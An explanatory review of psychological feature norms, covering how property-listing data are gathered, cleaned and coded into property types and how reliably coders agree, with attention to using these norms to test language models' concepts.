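# Property types from human feature norms as a test of concepts in language models

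## What are feature norms, and how are they made?

Feature norms are published datasets of the properties people give when a researcher asks them to describe a concept. About thirty people see the word *apple* and write what comes to mind, and the dataset records how many wrote "is red", how many wrote "grows on trees", and so on. It does the same for several hundred other words. In this literature, a concept is what a person knows about a kind of thing, such as apples or justice, and each concept has a one-word name. A property is anything people say about the concept. Psychologists often call properties "features", which is why the datasets are called feature norms. They call the task property listing.

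Psychologists have gathered feature norms since the 1970s to study how people store and use the meanings of words. Researchers now also compare these lists with language models, the programs that produce the text of chatbots, to test whether the models represent concepts as people do. For many of these comparisons, they first sort the listed properties into types, such as perceptual or functional. Making the lists involves many human decisions, which affect what the comparisons can find.

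### The idea that concepts have parts

Property listing makes sense only if a concept has parts that a person can name. *The Classical View* (Smith and Medin, 1981) describes the oldest account, in which those parts are defining properties. A narrower concept contains the defining properties of the broader one and adds others. For example, a quadrilateral is a closed figure with four sides, and a square is a quadrilateral with equal sides and equal angles. Similarly, *robin* contains the defining properties of *bird*, such as being animate and feathered.

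Everyday concepts don't fit this well. People confirm that a typical member belongs to a category (a robin is a bird) faster than they confirm an atypical one (a chicken is a bird), though by definition both belong equally. In 1974 Edward Smith, Edward Shoben and Lance Rips proposed a model to explain the difference, and Shoben, Rips and Smith (1978), in *Issues in Semantic Memory*, set it out again in answer to critics. In their model a word has characteristic properties as well as defining ones; for *bird*, a certain size is characteristic. To check whether one thing is a kind of another, a person first compares all the properties of both. If the overlap is very high (robin and bird) or very low (pencil and bird), the person answers at once. If it is intermediate, as with a penguin or a bat, the person goes on to a slower second stage and compares only the defining properties.

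To test an account like this, a researcher has to know which properties people attach to a word. For *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) took twenty members from each of six categories, such as furniture and fruit, and asked 400 students to list the properties of six members each, with a minute and a half per word. The instructions warned against free association, such as writing "father" for "bicycle" because bicycles reminded you of your father. Rosch and Mervis scored each property by how many members of the category had it, then added up the scores for each member. Members with high totals were the ones that other people had rated as typical. The rank correlation between the totals and the typicality ratings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 means that the two orderings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated.

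Hardly any property was common to all twenty members of a category. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 properties in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suspected that people feel sure a category has a definition because they think of its typical members, which share many properties.

### From answers to counts

Most later norms follow a procedure close to the one in McRae, de Sa and Seidenberg (1997), *On the Nature and Scope of Featural Representations of Word Meaning*. Three hundred students at McGill University each received a form with twenty concept names and room for ten properties under each. The instructions asked for physical properties (looks, sound, smell, feel, taste), uses, and encyclopaedic facts such as where a thing comes from. Thirty students described each concept. The students described concepts like *dog* and *desk* easily but found it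 "hard" or "strange" to describe broad categories. Almost a quarter of the answers for *furniture* were examples of furniture. McRae and colleagues dropped the broad categories from most of their analyses and kept 190 concepts.

Other teams have asked for properties in different ways. Kremer and Baroni (2010), in *A Set of Semantic Norms for German and Italian*, told teenagers to imagine alien visitors who knew every word of the language except one. Buchanan, Valentine and Maxwell (2019), in *English semantic feature production norms*, showed online workers a sample answer for *duck* that listed sixteen properties, from "waddles" to "is edible". Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, had participants start each line from a drop-down menu that offered *is*, *has*, *does*, *made of* and a blank for anything else.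 All of these choices affect the answers, because people who have just been told to think about looks and uses will write about them.

The raw answers are a mess, since thirty people rarely word anything alike. So the researchers clean them.

Researchers first remove qualifiers such as "usually", "very" and "really", so "usually has a tail" becomes "has a tail". McRae and colleagues reasoned that the number of people who list a property already carries this information, because more people will list a property that more members of the category have. That assumption is convenient but probably loose. In the raw data that Devereux and colleagues print for *turtle*, eight people had written "is green", and nobody would read that as an estimate of how many turtles are green.

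Next they split compound answers. "Has four wheels" becomes "has four wheels" and "has wheels", because they count it as two pieces of information, and "is green or red" becomes "is green" and "is red". Devereux and colleagues automated much of this step and then had to check the results by hand. In splitting "lays eggs", for example, their software had recorded sixteen people as saying that a turtle "does lay".

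Merging synonyms takes the most judgement. The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain's *Property Norms* page gives the example of *apple*, where "tastes good", "is delicious" and "is yummy" all count as "is tasty". Devereux and colleagues had a sensible test for doubtful cases. If different people wrote "made of cloth", "made of fabric" and "made of material", and almost nobody wrote more than one of them, the three phrases probably expressed the same idea. Researchers also have to merge synonyms across concepts, so that dogs, which "live in packs", and other animals that "live in groups" get the same property.

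The last step is to count how many participants listed each property for each concept. This number is the property's production frequency. Most teams then apply a cut-off to remove associations peculiar to one person. McRae and colleagues kept a property only if at least five of the thirty participants had listed it for a concept, which reduced 54,685 responses to 1,242 distinct properties. Devereux and colleagues publish every property that two or more people listed and let users choose their own cut-off.

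Buchanan and colleagues handle several of these steps differently. They reduce answers to single root words, so "four legs" becomes two entries, *four* and *leg*. In *Eliciting semantic properties*, Chaigneau, Canessa and colleagues (2020) complain that the whole procedure rests on an implicit consensus, and that researchers rarely discuss openly how each choice affects the result.

### The datasets that model researchers use

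Work on language models often uses two sets of feature norms. The McRae norms, which Ken McRae and three colleagues published in 2005, cover 541 living and non-living things and draw on about 725 participants. Devereux and colleagues call them the gold standard, and built their own set, the CSLB norms, partly to extend them. The CSLB norms cover 638 concrete concepts, with thirty participants for each, drawn from a pool of 123 British English speakers, many of whom did several sessions.

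*Dandelion* is the only flower in the McRae norms, so "is a flower" looks like a feature unique to dandelions. To fix this in the CSLB norms, Devereux and colleagues added buttercups, daisies and other flowers, and tried to give every concept at least one close relative.

Both sets consist of nouns for things one can see or touch. Buchanan and colleagues published a larger set of 4,436 concepts that also includes verbs and adjectives. Other teams have published norms in Italian, German, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese.

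### Concepts as rows of numbers

Once the counting is over, each concept is a row of production frequencies, which mathematicians call a vector. Here are three concepts with invented counts out of thirty:

| Property | apple | cherry | brick |
|---|---|---|---|
| is red | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| is sweet | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| grows on trees | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| is heavy | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Researchers usually measure how alike two concepts are with the cosine. Each concept's four numbers define an arrow, and the cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when the concepts share no property. To compute it, one multiplies the two concepts' counts for each property, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the two arrows' lengths. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts, which gives 18 for *apple*, 17 for *cherry* and 15 for *brick*.

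For apple and cherry, the products are 72, 108 and 96, which add up to 276. Dividing by 18 × 17 gives 0.90. Apple and brick share only redness, so the sum is 54, and 54 / (18 × 15) is 0.20. Cherry and brick also share only redness, but more people mentioned it for cherry than for apple, so the result is higher, at 108 / (17 × 15) = 0.42.

The example also shows why the cleaning matters. If the researchers had left "is sweet" for the apple and "tastes sweet" for the cherry as separate properties, the 108 would drop out of the first sum, and the similarity of apple and cherry would fall from 0.90 to 0.55 because of a difference in wording alone.

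Real vectors are far longer and contain mostly zeros. In the 1997 data, no concept had more than 27 of the 1,242 properties, so every row contained at least 1,215 zeros. According to Chaigneau and colleagues, the cosine became the standard similarity measure for such data "without much scrutiny", and other measures exist.

### Language models and embeddings

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing by having it predict each next word (strictly, each token, which may be only a piece of a word) and adjusting its internal numbers to make the word that actually followed more probable. After "An apple is a kind of", a trained model might give "fruit" a probability of 0.8 and "hammer" a probability close to 0. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words gives the probability of a whole sentence. A researcher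 can therefore check whether "An apple is red" is more probable than "An apple is heavy" without asking the model anything. Chatbots choose each word of a reply from such probabilities and have been trained further to follow instructions, so a researcher can also give them the property listing task in much the same words as a person would get.

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which researchers call an embedding. Latent semantic analysis, a technique from the 1990s, also represents words as numbers. It starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each document and compresses the table into a much shorter list of numbers per word. Words that occur in similar documents get similar numbers, even if they never occur in the same document. Devereux and colleagues give the example of "human" and "user". They used the technique on their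 own norms, with concepts in place of documents, to look for synonyms such as "is absorbent" and "does absorb". A modern language model learns its embeddings through prediction and computes them afresh for each sentence, so "organ" next to "piano" gets different numbers from "organ" next to "kidney".

An embedding and a row of feature norms are both vectors, and cosine similarity works on either. Each column in the norms has a name, such as "is red", but an embedding's columns are unnamed, so we can't look up where a model represents redness.

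One way around this is to compare similarities. The norms give 0.90, 0.20 and 0.42 for the three pairs above, and a model's embeddings might give 0.80, 0.30 and 0.40. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two such sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. To calculate it, we express each number as a distance from its set's average, in units of that set's standard deviation (its typical spread). We then multiply the paired values, add the products, and divide by the number of pairs minus one. The result here is 0.99, but three pairs are too few to support a conclusion, and real comparisons use thousands. The correlation also ignores the overall level of the similarities, so a model whose similarities were all 0.1 higher would get the same score.

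Devereux and colleagues compared their norms with the McRae norms on the 415 concepts that appear in both. The number of properties per concept correlated at 0.35. Squaring that gives 0.12, so the two sets have about an eighth of their variation in common on that measure, although Devereux and colleagues call them highly correlated. The similarities between concepts agreed better, with a rank correlation of 0.62. That is roughly how well two groups of people matched after similar instructions and similar cleaning, so a model's correlation of 0.6 with either set should be judged against that figure.

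### What people leave out

McRae and colleagues treated the lists as evidence about word meaning, not as a literal record of it. People draw on what they know when they write, but they don't write all of it. Kremer and Baroni, as well as Buchanan and colleagues, take one theory of how people make the lists from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. On this theory, a person asked about dogs imagines a dog, quite possibly the family pet, and lists some of its properties. The list would be somewhat different if the person were asked on another day or imagined another dog.

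People often leave out obvious properties. In the raw *turtle* data, 23 of the 30 participants mentioned the shell, but only four mentioned skin, three that a turtle eats, and two that it has a head. Presumably all 30 knew that turtles have heads. Kremer and Baroni note that people tend to list properties that distinguish a concept from others, either because they think the task calls for this or because such properties come to mind first. A cut-off of five mentions would remove the turtle's skin, eating and head from the data.

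A zero in the norms therefore means that too few people listed the property, which may still be true of the item. In 1975, Rosch and Mervis partly addressed this by having two judges credit an item with any property that someone had listed for another member of the category and that was plainly true of the item too. The standard procedure since then has no such step, so a test that treats unlisted properties as false may include some that are true.

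People also leave out knowledge that is hard to put into words. Kremer and Baroni point out that people easily write that a door is for people to use, but don't write where the handle is or how big it is. Many animals are recognisable from the way they move, but people write little more about a frog's movement than that it jumps.

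## What types of property do researchers distinguish?

After cleaning a set of feature norms, researchers often sort the properties into types. They put "is red" and "is round" in one type and "is a fruit" and "is a vehicle" in another, so that they can check, for instance, whether people describe animals mainly by their looks. A coding scheme is a set of such types with rules for assigning properties to them. Bolognesi, Pilgram and van den Heerik (2016), in *Reliability in content analysis*, list nine schemes and adaptations from 2001 to 2013, with between four and 37 types each. Their designers were studying different things, such as brain damage or abstract words, and chose types that suited their own questions.

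### Types based on the senses

Some people with brain damage lose much of what they know about living things but still know about tools, and others show the reverse. In 1984 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice proposed the sensory–functional theory to explain this. It holds that people know animals mostly by how they look and sound, and tools mostly by what they are for, so damage to sensory knowledge should affect knowledge of animals more. To test the theory, researchers had to count sensory and functional properties separately.

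*Conceptual Structure within and between Modalities* (Dilkina and Lambon Ralph, 2013) describes a scheme of four property types that Peter Garrard and three colleagues used in 2001. For an elephant, "has a trunk" would be sensory and "can carry people" would be functional, a type that includes a thing's actions and activities as well as its uses. "Lives in Africa" would be encyclopaedic, because it links the elephant to something else, and "is an animal" would be categorizing. Twenty volunteers named the category of each item and then completed phrases such as "an elephant is", "an elephant has" and "an elephant can". Half of the resulting properties were sensory, 28% functional, 15% encyclopaedic and 7% categorizing. These shares depended partly on the prompts, since volunteers gave two to six answers to each phrase but only had to name the category once.

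George Cree and Ken McRae argued in 2003 that a split between sensory and functional knowledge was too coarse to explain what patients lose. They divided sensory properties into seven types:

- colour ("is yellow")
- visible parts and surfaces ("has a handle")
- visible motion ("jumps")
- sound ("whistles")
- touch ("is cold")
- taste ("is sour")
- smell ("smells of smoke")

Cree and McRae added to these a functional type, for how people interact with a thing, and an encyclopaedic type for the rest. They set taxonomic properties apart, so some authors count nine types and others ten. They chose types that, in their view, different parts of the brain process. For example, they linked colour to the rear underside of the temporal lobes, and function to an area of the left frontal lobe that helps to plan movements. Dilkina and Lambon Ralph's table of regions lists only "multiple regions" for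 encyclopaedic properties. The finer division was useful because visible motion matters a good deal for telling animals apart but hardly at all for fruit and vegetables, where colour matters more.

The CSLB norms use a shorter list of five types: visual perceptual, other perceptual, functional, taxonomic and encyclopaedic. *Explainable Semantic Space by Grounding Language to Vision with Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning* (2021) is one of the works that use these labels to test embeddings. Its test covers the 390 properties that at least five concepts share. Of these, 156 are visual ("has wheels", "has pages"), 29 involve other senses ("is heavy", "is juicy"), 94 are functional, 46 are taxonomic and 65 are encyclopaedic. One of the 29, "smells good", is an evaluation as well as a perception, but the CSLB scheme has no separate type for evaluations.

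### Types based on an imagined scene

Wu and Barsalou (2009), in *Perceptual simulation in conceptual combination*, divide properties into four classes. Their scheme draws on Barsalou's theory that people describe a thing by imagining it. People usually imagine a thing in a setting. *Emotional words can be embodied or disembodied* (Abbassi, Blanchette and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an apple, which a person may picture on a branch in a garden, with somebody eating it and enjoying the taste. Entity properties describe the apple itself, situational properties describe the garden and the eater, and introspective properties describe the enjoyment. Taxonomic properties describe the apple's place among other kinds of thing.

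Each class contains narrower types. Bolognesi and colleagues revised the list so that it would also suit abstract words, and ended up with twenty:

| Class | Narrower types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | perceptual properties; non-perceptual properties; components and materials; larger wholes; behaviours | seagull: white; president: important; airplane: wings; tree: nature; swan: swims |
| Situational | objects; participants; actions; properties of other things present; functions; locations; times and events | matches: candle; newspaper: journalist; alcohol: drinking; coffee: tired; airplane: travel; rhino: Africa; sweater: winter |
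| Introspective | evaluations; emotions; contingencies and complex cognitive operations | swan: beautiful; war: sad; dove: peace |
| Taxonomic | synonyms and linguistic clues; antonyms; broader categories; narrower categories; neighbours in the same category | carpet: rug; hardness: softness; apple: fruit; pen: quill; zebra: horse |

Other teams have divided the properties differently. Frassinelli and Lenci (2012), in *Concepts in context*, used 24 narrower types in the same four classes. Kremer and Baroni added types for materials and for roles such as "pet", and a fifth class for miscellaneous remarks, such as "I own some" for shoes. Papers described as following Wu and Barsalou may use different versions of the list, so readers need to check which one.

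The introspective class includes more than feelings, so a large share of introspective properties doesn't necessarily mean that people wrote about how things make them feel. For example, "peace" counts as an introspective property of a dove because linking the two takes a mental operation, even though the link isn't a feeling. In Frassinelli and Lenci's analysis of eight concepts, 68% of the introspective properties were contingencies, such as "is good with cinnamon" for an apple, and 2% were emotions.

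The number of properties in this class also depends on the instructions participants receive. The instructions for the McRae norms, quoted in *The semantic richness of abstract concepts*, didn't mention feelings, whereas Frassinelli and Lenci's examples of suitable answers included "excitement" for Christmas and "hate" for soup.

### Types based on where an answer comes from

A person may also answer without imagining anything. Someone who reads "bee" could write "hive" simply because English has the word "beehive". In *Property generation reflects word association and situated simulation*, Santos, Chaigneau and colleagues (2011) wanted to separate these answers from descriptions of an imagined scene. As they expected, the word-based answers came earlier.

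Their linguistic class contains what the other schemes mostly lack, a place for lexical properties. Abbassi and colleagues list the relations that count:

- the other half of a compound ("hive" for "bee")
- a synonym ("automobile" for "car")
- an antonym ("bad" for "good")
- a shared root ("selfish" for "self")
- a similar sound ("dumpy" for "lumpy")

Santos and colleagues put taxonomic answers, such as "insect" for "bee", in one class. They put all other answers in a single class for objects and situations, including "wings" and "flowers" for "bee" and even "boring" for "golf". The scheme distinguishes content only coarsely because they were interested in where an answer comes from, and in their theory these three all come from the imagined scene.

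### Types for abstract words

Schemes made for objects suit abstract words poorly, since sympathy, for example, has no colour or parts. In *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*, Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018) adapted a scheme by Barsalou and Katja Wiemer-Hastings to 296 abstract German nouns. Psychologists disagree about whether people understand such words through other words alone, or whether the meanings are also grounded in, or connected to, perception, action, feeling or social experience. Harpaintner and colleagues chose property types that reflect this dispute.

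Answers to *sympathy* illustrate all five original types. "Hug" is a sensorimotor property, "friends" a social constellation and "joy" an internal state or emotion. "Sun" is an association, because it has a symbolic link to sympathy but doesn't describe it, and "karma" is another abstract concept. The sensorimotor type has seven subtypes, including one for sensations inside the body, such as "stomach ache" for *hunger*. A property can have two codes. For example, "to paint", for *talent*, is both visual and motor.

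For their main analysis, Harpaintner and colleagues merged "association" and "other abstract concept" into a single type, verbal association, assuming that both reflect links between words. That is a strong assumption for "karma", which a participant might well have offered as a thought about sympathy rather than as a linked word. Their rules also put every answer that was itself one of the study's 296 nouns under "other abstract concept". "Joy" was not one of those nouns, but if it had been, the rules would have put that answer to *sympathy* there too. An answer's type could therefore depend on which other words the researchers chose.

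*Indirect experiential grounding* (2025) describes a later version with separate types for mental states and emotions. In that version, a property can have several codes, but a property coded as verbal association can have no other code.

### The schemes side by side

The table shows where six familiar sorts of property fall in each scheme.

| Scheme | Perceptual | Functional | Taxonomic | Introspective | Lexical | Situational |
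|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrard and colleagues | sensory | functional | categorizing | encyclopaedic | no type | encyclopaedic |
| Cree and McRae | seven sensory types | functional | set apart | encyclopaedic | no type | encyclopaedic |
| CSLB norms | visual; other perceptual | functional | taxonomic | encyclopaedic | no type | encyclopaedic |
| Wu and Barsalou | entity | situational | taxonomic | introspective | mostly taxonomic | situational |
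| Santos and colleagues | object or situation | object or situation | taxonomic | object or situation | linguistic | object or situation |
| Harpaintner and colleagues | sensorimotor | no type; actions are sensorimotor | verbal association | internal state and emotion | verbal association | social constellation; otherwise by content |

The first three schemes put feelings and settings in the same type. A researcher who scores a language model by the CSLB types therefore can't tell from the encyclopaedic score whether the model differs from people on feelings, on settings, or on neither. The Wu and Barsalou scheme separates feelings from settings, but it classes synonyms as taxonomic, along with properties like "is a fruit".

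### One concept in four schemes

Suppose six people describe a bee and write "hive", "insect", "yellow", "stings", "makes honey" and "scary". Santos and colleagues published their code for "hive". The other codes below follow from the definitions, and a coder could dispute some of them.

| Answer | Garrard and colleagues | Cree and McRae | Wu and Barsalou | Santos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
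| hive | encyclopaedic | encyclopaedic | situational (location) | linguistic |
| insect | categorizing | taxonomic | taxonomic | taxonomic |
| yellow | sensory | colour | entity (perceptual) | object or situation |
| stings | functional | visible motion or touch | entity (behaviour) | object or situation |
| makes honey | functional | encyclopaedic | entity (behaviour) | object or situation |
| scary | encyclopaedic | encyclopaedic | introspective (emotion) | object or situation |

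"Hive" gets three different codes. Under Wu and Barsalou it is situational, because a hive is a place where one finds bees, regardless of how the participant arrived at the answer. The linguistic code is a guess about how the participant arrived at it, and the answer alone cannot confirm that guess. Abbassi and colleagues describe a person who imagines a bee buzzing around flowers and then flying towards a hive, and this person would also write "hive".

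The wording of an answer can also change its type. "Makes honey" describes what bees do, but "honey" alone would fall under Santos and colleagues' rule about compounds, because of "honeybee". Researchers often remove such differences when they clean feature norms, so the raw answers are better than the published norms for separating lexical properties from the rest.

### Does a function belong to the object?

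Wu and Barsalou class cutting as a property of the situation, because a knife cuts only when somebody uses it for that, though most people would probably call it a property of the knife. Bolognesi and colleagues define a function as the goal or role that a thing serves for an agent, often a human one. They contrast this with behaviour, such as an airplane's flying, which is an entity property. Travel is a function of an airplane because people use it for that, and "protection" is a function of an army by the same reasoning. Making honey could then be a function of bees for a participant who had beekeepers in mind.

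Counting functions as situational properties rather than as properties of the object changes the totals considerably. In Kremer and Baroni's German norms, function is the most common of the narrower types, with 1,492 of 10,010 answers. Situational properties make up 35% of the answers if functions are included and 20% if they are not. Anyone who compares people with a model on situational properties has to use the same rule for both, and a result under one rule is weak evidence of what the result would be under the other.

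Even where "functional" is a separate type, its meaning varies. *The Role of Body-Related and Environmental Sources of Knowledge* describes two studies that disagreed about the sensory–functional theory of the brain, largely because they defined the word differently. In both, people underlined the visual and functional parts of dictionary definitions. Martha Farah and James McClelland counted a property as functional only if it described what a thing did or was for. They found a much higher ratio of visual to functional properties for living things than for artefacts, as the theory predicts. Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton compared sensory properties with all the others, and the difference between living things and artefacts was no longer statistically significant.

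More recent definitions of functional properties still differ. *Lexical Leveraging in Novel Word Learning* classifies "eats food" as a functional property of a cat. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* limits functional properties to an object's use or purpose and puts an animal's diet in a separate type.

### Is "encyclopaedic" a type at all?

In practice, "encyclopaedic" means "other" rather than a particular kind of knowledge, such as the kind found in books. Cree and McRae used it for every property that was not perceptual, functional or taxonomic, and *Lexical Leveraging in Novel Word Learning* explicitly defines it as information that doesn't fit the other three types. For the bee, it would include where bees live, the food they make and the fear they cause.

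The contents of the "encyclopaedic" type also change when researchers add or remove other types. The coding scheme in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* has separate types for location and for animals' habitat and diet, so its encyclopaedic type mostly covers the material of objects, such as plastic. Bolognesi and colleagues count materials as entity properties, in the same type as parts. *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3* (2022), which compares people with the language model GPT-3, uses the CSLB types plus a "conceptual" type for properties that would otherwise be functional or encyclopaedic. Its share of encyclopaedic properties therefore doesn't measure the same thing as the share in the CSLB norms.

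Cree and McRae were mainly interested in which kinds of sensory and functional knowledge distinguish one category from another, so they could leave the remaining properties unsorted in a residual encyclopaedic type. But because this type can mix different kinds of property, there may be no single cause when a model produces too many or too few encyclopaedic properties.

### Is "insect" knowledge of bees or of words?

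When people describe something, they often name its category, but researchers often discard these answers. Devereux and colleagues label these properties taxonomic in the CSLB norms but leave them out of their own analyses because, they say, psychologists don't normally regard them as true properties of a concept. Frassinelli and Lenci call the link between a thing and its broader category "strictly language related". Bolognesi and colleagues also count synonyms and antonyms as taxonomic in their flowchart for coders, so "rug" for a carpet gets the same label as "fruit" for an apple.

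Kremer and Baroni have some evidence for the verbal view. Their Italian participants wrote "object" 72 times, "construction" 36 times and "structure" 16 times, while their German participants never wrote any of the three. Presumably both groups know equally well that a chair is an object. Kremer and Baroni's explanation is that the Italian word *oggetto* suggests something man-made and sounds natural in a written definition, while the German *Objekt* is very abstract and the alternative, *Sache*, is colloquial.

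Still, a person who learns that a bee is an insect can infer that it has six legs. Learning that a carpet is also called a rug adds nothing else to what one knows about carpets. Since category membership supports inferences about other properties, it seems wrong to treat it as only a fact about words. Santos and colleagues' decision to keep taxonomic answers separate from linguistic ones therefore looks like the safer choice.

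Researchers also disagree about which answers name a category. *Lexical Leveraging in Novel Word Learning* classifies "is a pet" as taxonomic, but Kremer and Baroni classify it as situational because they consider it a role. In the McRae norms, "carnivore" is a category and "eats meat" is a behaviour. Kremer and Baroni saw no difference in information between the two and recorded both as "eats meat".

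### Fixed ratings instead of lists

Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, object to building concepts out of listed properties. If the concept *bird* consists of wings, feathers and a beak, those parts are also complex concepts that people have to learn. A wing has its own properties, which have further properties in turn, so the analysis never reaches anything basic. They add that no brain system exists specifically to represent wings, so a list of properties can't explain why the brain organises concepts as it does. They grant that such lists serve a different aim, describing what things there are, how similar they are and how they group into categories.

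Their alternative is 65 rating dimensions fixed in advance. They chose these on the principles that any aspect of experience can contribute to a concept, including emotions and the sense of time, and that each dimension should correspond to a brain system that imaging can distinguish from others. Of these dimensions, 33 concern the senses and movement, including 15 that are visual. The other 32 cover space, time, causes, social life, thought, emotion, drives and attention. For nouns, they describe the colour dimension as "having a characteristic or defining colour" and the fear dimension as "someone or something that makes you feel afraid".

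Participants rate every word on every dimension that applies to it, so a property doesn't go missing just because nobody thought of it. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023) explains that the McRae norms have 2,526 properties and mostly zeros, whereas the Binder ratings have few dimensions and dense values. The Binder ratings are also much coarser. A bee would presumably score high for small size, sound, pain and fear, but "insect" and "hive" have no matching dimensions because the list contains no taxonomic or lexical ones.

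The existing dimensions are also coarse. *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (2018) identifies the main limitation, which is that the ratings show how salient a dimension is for a concept but not necessarily its value. A lemon and a cherry can both score high on colour, but the scores don't show that one is yellow and the other red. The temperature dimension is for things that are "hot or cold to the touch", so ice and a lit stove could get the same rating. For brightness and size, Binder and colleagues avoided the problem by using a separate dimension for each end of the scale.

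The 65 dimensions may not be more basic than features such as wings. One dimension is for music and another is for having "human or human-like intentions, plans, or goals", which are both complicated ideas by ordinary standards. Binder and colleagues can reply that a dimension is "basic" if the brain has a system for processing that kind of experience, as it does for faces. This defends the choice of dimensions as a theory of the brain, but the ratings still come from people who read a description in words and answer using whatever they know about the thing.

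## How reliably can properties be sorted into types?

Once researchers have chosen a coding scheme, people called coders read thousands of properties and give each one a type. Two coders can interpret the same property differently, so researchers usually have them sort some of the same properties separately and measure how often they agree. If they often disagree, the share of introspective properties in a dataset depends partly on who did the sorting.

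### Why a percentage isn't enough

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of properties that two coders put in the same type. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that this figure is misleading because coders can agree by chance. Coders who choose at random will agree half the time with two types but only a third of the time with three, so a scheme with few types looks more reliable than it is. Chance agreement also rises when one type is very common. If there are two types and both coders randomly label 95% of properties as perceptual, they will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²), so 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

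Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 properties. One labels 50 as entity properties, 30 as situational and 20 as introspective, while the other labels 60 as entity, 20 as situational and 20 as introspective. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would both have chosen "entity" for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the properties, "situational" for 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and "introspective" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which add up to a chance agreement of 0.40. If they agree on 80 properties, kappa is (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.67, or two thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance.

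A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers have no settled rule for the values in between, but many treat anything above 0.80 as good and sometimes accept 0.67. Because kappa corrects for chance, it can be much lower than raw agreement. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), human coders who looked for features such as singing in ethnographic texts agreed 89% of the time, but their average kappa was 0.57.

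Cohen's kappa is for two coders, and it treats every disagreement as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of coders, tolerates missing codes, and lets the researcher decide how serious each kind of disagreement is:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A researcher might count a confusion between colour and touch as half a disagreement and a confusion between colour and emotion as a whole one. Alpha depends on these weights, and Artstein and Poesio warn that alphas calculated with different weights are hard to compare. If every disagreement counts as a whole one, alpha is usually close to kappa. In the example above, the coders disagree on 20% of the properties and would be expected to disagree on about 60% by chance, so alpha is also 0.67.

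Both measures normally assume that each property has exactly one type, but some schemes, including Harpaintner and colleagues', allow two. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, offer a kappa for such cases. It treats each type as a separate yes-or-no question, calculates observed and chance agreement for each question, and pools them.

### How much the scheme and the training matter

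Bolognesi and colleagues repeatedly measured agreement between coders while they improved a coding scheme. The properties came from American English speakers' descriptions of 185 concrete and abstract concepts. The three researchers did the first rounds of coding themselves.

The coders first used a flat scheme of 19 types that Gabriel Recchia and Michael Jones had devised for *The semantic richness of abstract concepts*. With no training and only brief descriptions to go by, they reached an alpha of 0.36. Each coder had come to favour certain types. The scheme had no type for antonyms, such as "softness" for *hardness*, and some of its types overlapped. "Treat", for *ice cream*, could be an evaluation or a broader category, and "efficient", for *factory*, fitted three types.

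The second round used only the four top-level classes of the Wu and Barsalou scheme, and alpha rose to 0.76. Most of the remaining disagreements were about abstract concepts, particularly whether their properties were introspective or situational. Some coders classed "safety" for *provider* as introspective and others as situational, since a person with a good provider both feels safe and is in a safe situation. "Need" for *provider* and "motivation" for *purpose* caused the same disagreement.

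The researchers then met for five weekly training sessions of about two and a half hours. They merged narrower types that they couldn't tell apart, such as internal parts, external parts and materials. They wrote examples and counterexamples for each type, and drew a flowchart that leads a coder from the broad class to the narrower type. Finally, they coded a new batch of properties, and so did three novices who had only the written materials.

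| Coders | Types | Properties | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, untrained | 19 on one level | 608 | 0.36 |
| Researchers, before training | 4 | 265 | 0.76 |
| Researchers, after training | 4 | 259 | 0.88 |
| Researchers, after training | 20 within the 4 | 259 | 0.84 |
| Novices with flowchart | 4 | 259 | 0.84 |
| Novices with flowchart | 20 within the 4 | 259 | 0.81 |

The number of types can't have been the main problem with the first scheme, because the final scheme had 20 types, one more than the first, and even novices used it consistently. Bolognesi and colleagues had mainly blamed the large number of types and the lack of structure. Clearer definitions, the two-step choice and the flowchart probably mattered more than the number of types, but the researchers changed them together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

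The novices' result is the most useful one for anyone who wants to reuse the scheme, because people who develop a scheme together also develop unwritten habits. The difference between novices and researchers wasn't statistically significant, but the novices still had trouble telling introspective properties from situational ones. For *plant*, "water" can be situational, as an object found near plants, or introspective, because the scheme counts things a plant requires as introspective.

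### What earlier studies reported

Many of the datasets researchers rely on have weaker evidence of reliability. Of the nine studies that Bolognesi and colleagues reviewed, three reported no measure of agreement between coders, including those of Garrard and colleagues and of Cree and McRae, whose schemes others have borrowed. Two more, both with Barsalou as an author, reported agreement only as a percentage. For example, Wu and Barsalou's coders agreed on 91% of the properties in one experiment.

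The other four studies reported kappas between 0.68 and 0.94, but these figures aren't comparable. Kremer and Baroni's 0.84 for German and 0.68 for Italian each came from 100 properties, about 1% of the data. The 0.94 came from Italian norms by Montefinese and colleagues. A third person settled the disagreements between two coders, and the kappa measured how well the resulting codes matched a fourth person's. The study didn't report how often the first two coders had disagreed.

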